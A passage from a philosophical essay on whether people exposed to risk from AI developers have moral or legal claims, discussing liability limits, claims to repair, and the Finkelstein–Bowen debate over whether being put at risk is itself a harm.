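If a disaster killed many people but not everyone, victims' families could sue, but the company responsible could pay only until its money ran out. At $11.8 million for each death, a company worth $1 trillion would be bankrupt after about 85,000 deaths, and further deaths would cost its owners nothing more. If the disaster killed everyone, no one would be left to sue, judge the case or pay. The threat of damages therefore gives a company no more reason to prevent extinction than to prevent a disaster just large enough to bankrupt it.

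### Weaker claims or the wrong instrument?

People put at risk may have a strong claim to be protected, even though the law gives few of them a right to damages. Legal scholars have defended this rule on moral grounds. Scheuerman (2024), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, argues that a risk alone doesn't set back anyone's interests, and that neither utilitarianism nor justice supports paying people for having been exposed to one. His argument concerns payment after the exposure, not whether the exposure should have been prevented. A woman who got home safely may deserve no payment from the reckless driver behind her, but the police should still have stopped him.

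One way to measure a person's risk is by how often people like them get hurt. In *Risk, Death and Harm*, Adler (2003) thinks that imposing a risk in this sense should be neither a tort (a wrong for which the victim can sue) nor a crime, at least if the law may punish only what is harmful. That condition is doubtful. Drunk driving is a crime even when the driver hits nobody, and most people would want it to stay one even if they thought the other drivers had suffered no harm.

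People can have a claim against a company even if nobody is left to sue it, and extinction is the clearest example. Suppose one company's AI kills everybody and another's kills everybody except a few hundred people, who can sue for their families' deaths. It would be absurd to conclude that the first company did less wrong to the people it killed because nobody survived to take it to court. A lawsuit is a poor way to deal with a disaster that may leave nobody to bring one.

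This doesn't make each person's claim strong, because a 1 in 100,000 risk is still small. Whether 330 million such claims can outweigh a few large ones depends on whether small claims can be added together, as it did for Arthur's ten patients. The law lets an attorney general act for the public as a whole, which avoids the question because no one has to decide whether any one resident has enough to complain about.

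### What a wrongdoer owes

A person who has been wronged can have a claim that depends little on how much help would benefit them. A man whose injury can't be treated has no claim to assistance on the ex ante view, but a company that injured him through its own fault may still owe him compensation, an apology or a proper account of what happened. He has this *claim to repair* against the company, not against strangers, and he keeps it even if he is rich.

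Someone who is only at risk has no claim to repair, because they have not yet been harmed. But they may have a claim that whoever creates the risk should stop. A passer-by can tell a builder to stop dropping bricks from a roof before one hits her. Responsibility can therefore give both actual and possible victims a claim on an AI developer, for repair in the first case and for an end to the risk in the second.

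In their Rethink Priorities essay, Fischer and an anonymous co-author use an example to test how much weight a claim to repair should have. Bill has thrown a rock through Ann's window out of malice. He can either mend the window or save Carl, a stranger, from an extremely slow and agonising death, but not both. Bill has wronged Ann and owes Carl nothing special, yet he should plainly save Carl. They add that it would probably be immoral for Ann to insist that Bill mend her window.

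They use the case to answer people who think contractualists should put injustice before poverty. Their main example is a campaign for reparations to African Americans whose ancestors were slaves. They accept that the claims behind the campaign are strong, but doubt that those claims are stronger than that of a child who will die of malaria without help.

The example shows that a claim to repair doesn't always win, but it is an easy case because Ann loses only a pane of glass, which Bill can still mend next week. Responsibility can decide the matter when the stakes are equal. Suppose Bill has poisoned Ann, Carl is dying of a natural illness, and there is one dose that would save either of them. Most people would say that Bill should save Ann, because she would otherwise die from something he did to her.

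Carl is also certain to die without help, which makes him a poor stand-in for someone at risk from AI. If he had only a 1 in 10 million chance of dying, Bill could reasonably mend the window first. If a million people each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, mending it first would mean accepting 100 expected deaths, and few people would think a window mattered more. But a contractualist who refuses to add up small risks can't cite those expected deaths as the reason to help the million first. The window example shows that a serious need can outweigh a claim to repair, but not when many small risks amount to a serious need.

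### Is being put at risk already a harm?

Claire Finkelstein, a philosopher of law, argued in 2003 that being put at risk is itself a harm. If she is right, people in danger are already actual victims. Bowen (2022) argues against her view in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, starting with a case in which someone plays Russian roulette with a sleeping housemate. He or she points the gun at the woman and pulls the trigger, but it doesn't fire. The woman never finds out, so she loses no sleep and feels no fear, yet her housemate has clearly done something seriously wrong.

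Finkelstein's explanation, as Bowen presents it, is that people want not to be put at risk. If people's lives go worse when their desires are frustrated, the housemate has made the woman's life worse. One objection is that only well-informed desires should count, and a woman who knew everything would know that the gun wasn't going to fire. Bowen thinks Finkelstein can answer this by asking what the woman would want if she knew everything about the gun before the housemate pulled the trigger, but not whether it would fire.

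Bowen himself objects that we usually want to avoid risk only because we want to avoid getting hurt. Dan wants it to snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. If it snows but he never goes, getting the snow he wanted does him no good. Likewise, if the woman wanted to avoid the risk only so that she wouldn't get shot, and nobody shot her, she seems to be no worse off. Someone might want to be safe for its own sake, but what the housemate did would be just as wrong if the woman had no such desire.

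A second objection is that this view seems to count the same injury as worse for one person than for another. In one example, two people face a 50 per cent and a 25 per cent risk of an electric shock that would do either of them 100 units of harm. If a risk is a harm in proportion to its probability, the first person's risk is a harm of 50 units and the second's is a harm of 25. When both people get the shock, the first seems to have suffered 150 units and the second 125, though we would normally say that they had suffered equally. Finkelstein answers that once the shock happens, its harm absorbs the harm of the risk.

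| | Person with a 50% risk | Person with a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm if there is no shock | 50 | 25 |
| Total harm after a shock, without absorption | 150 | 125 |
| Total harm after a shock, with absorption | 100 | 100 |
| Extra harm from the shock itself, with absorption | 50 | 75 |

Bowen finds the last row implausible, since identical shocks should do identical harm. But prices can behave this way. Suppose two houses are worth $100,000 each until their owners learn of a coming flood, which has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the first house and a 25 per cent chance of destroying the second. Their prices fall to $50,000 and $75,000. If the flood then destroys both, the first owner loses another $50,000 and the second another $75,000, so each loses $100,000 in total.

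The comparison helps Finkelstein less if the flood misses. Prices recover, and only owners who had to sell or borrow while prices were low are worse off. This is close to Kavanaugh's rule, which allows damages to people exposed to a risk only if the exposure also hurt them in some other way. Finkelstein's argument requires the harm to last after the danger has passed, and Bowen gives good reasons to doubt that it does.

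Whether a risk is itself a harm matters less for AI than it may seem. If Finkelstein is right that it is, and AI puts everyone alive at risk, there are already eight billion actual victims, and giving priority to actual victims is no reason to ignore them. But on a scale where a life is worth 100, someone with a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would have suffered a harm of only 0.01. Their claim already has exactly that strength on the ex ante view, so calling the risk a harm doesn't make it any stronger.

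If Bowen is right, people at risk from AI haven't been harmed yet, but a reckless developer may still be wronging them, as the housemate wronged the sleeping woman. Unlike the housemate, the developer can reply that the people AI endangers may also benefit from it a great deal, whereas the woman had nothing to gain from the game. To rely on that reply, the developer would have to show how large the risk is and what it has done to reduce it.
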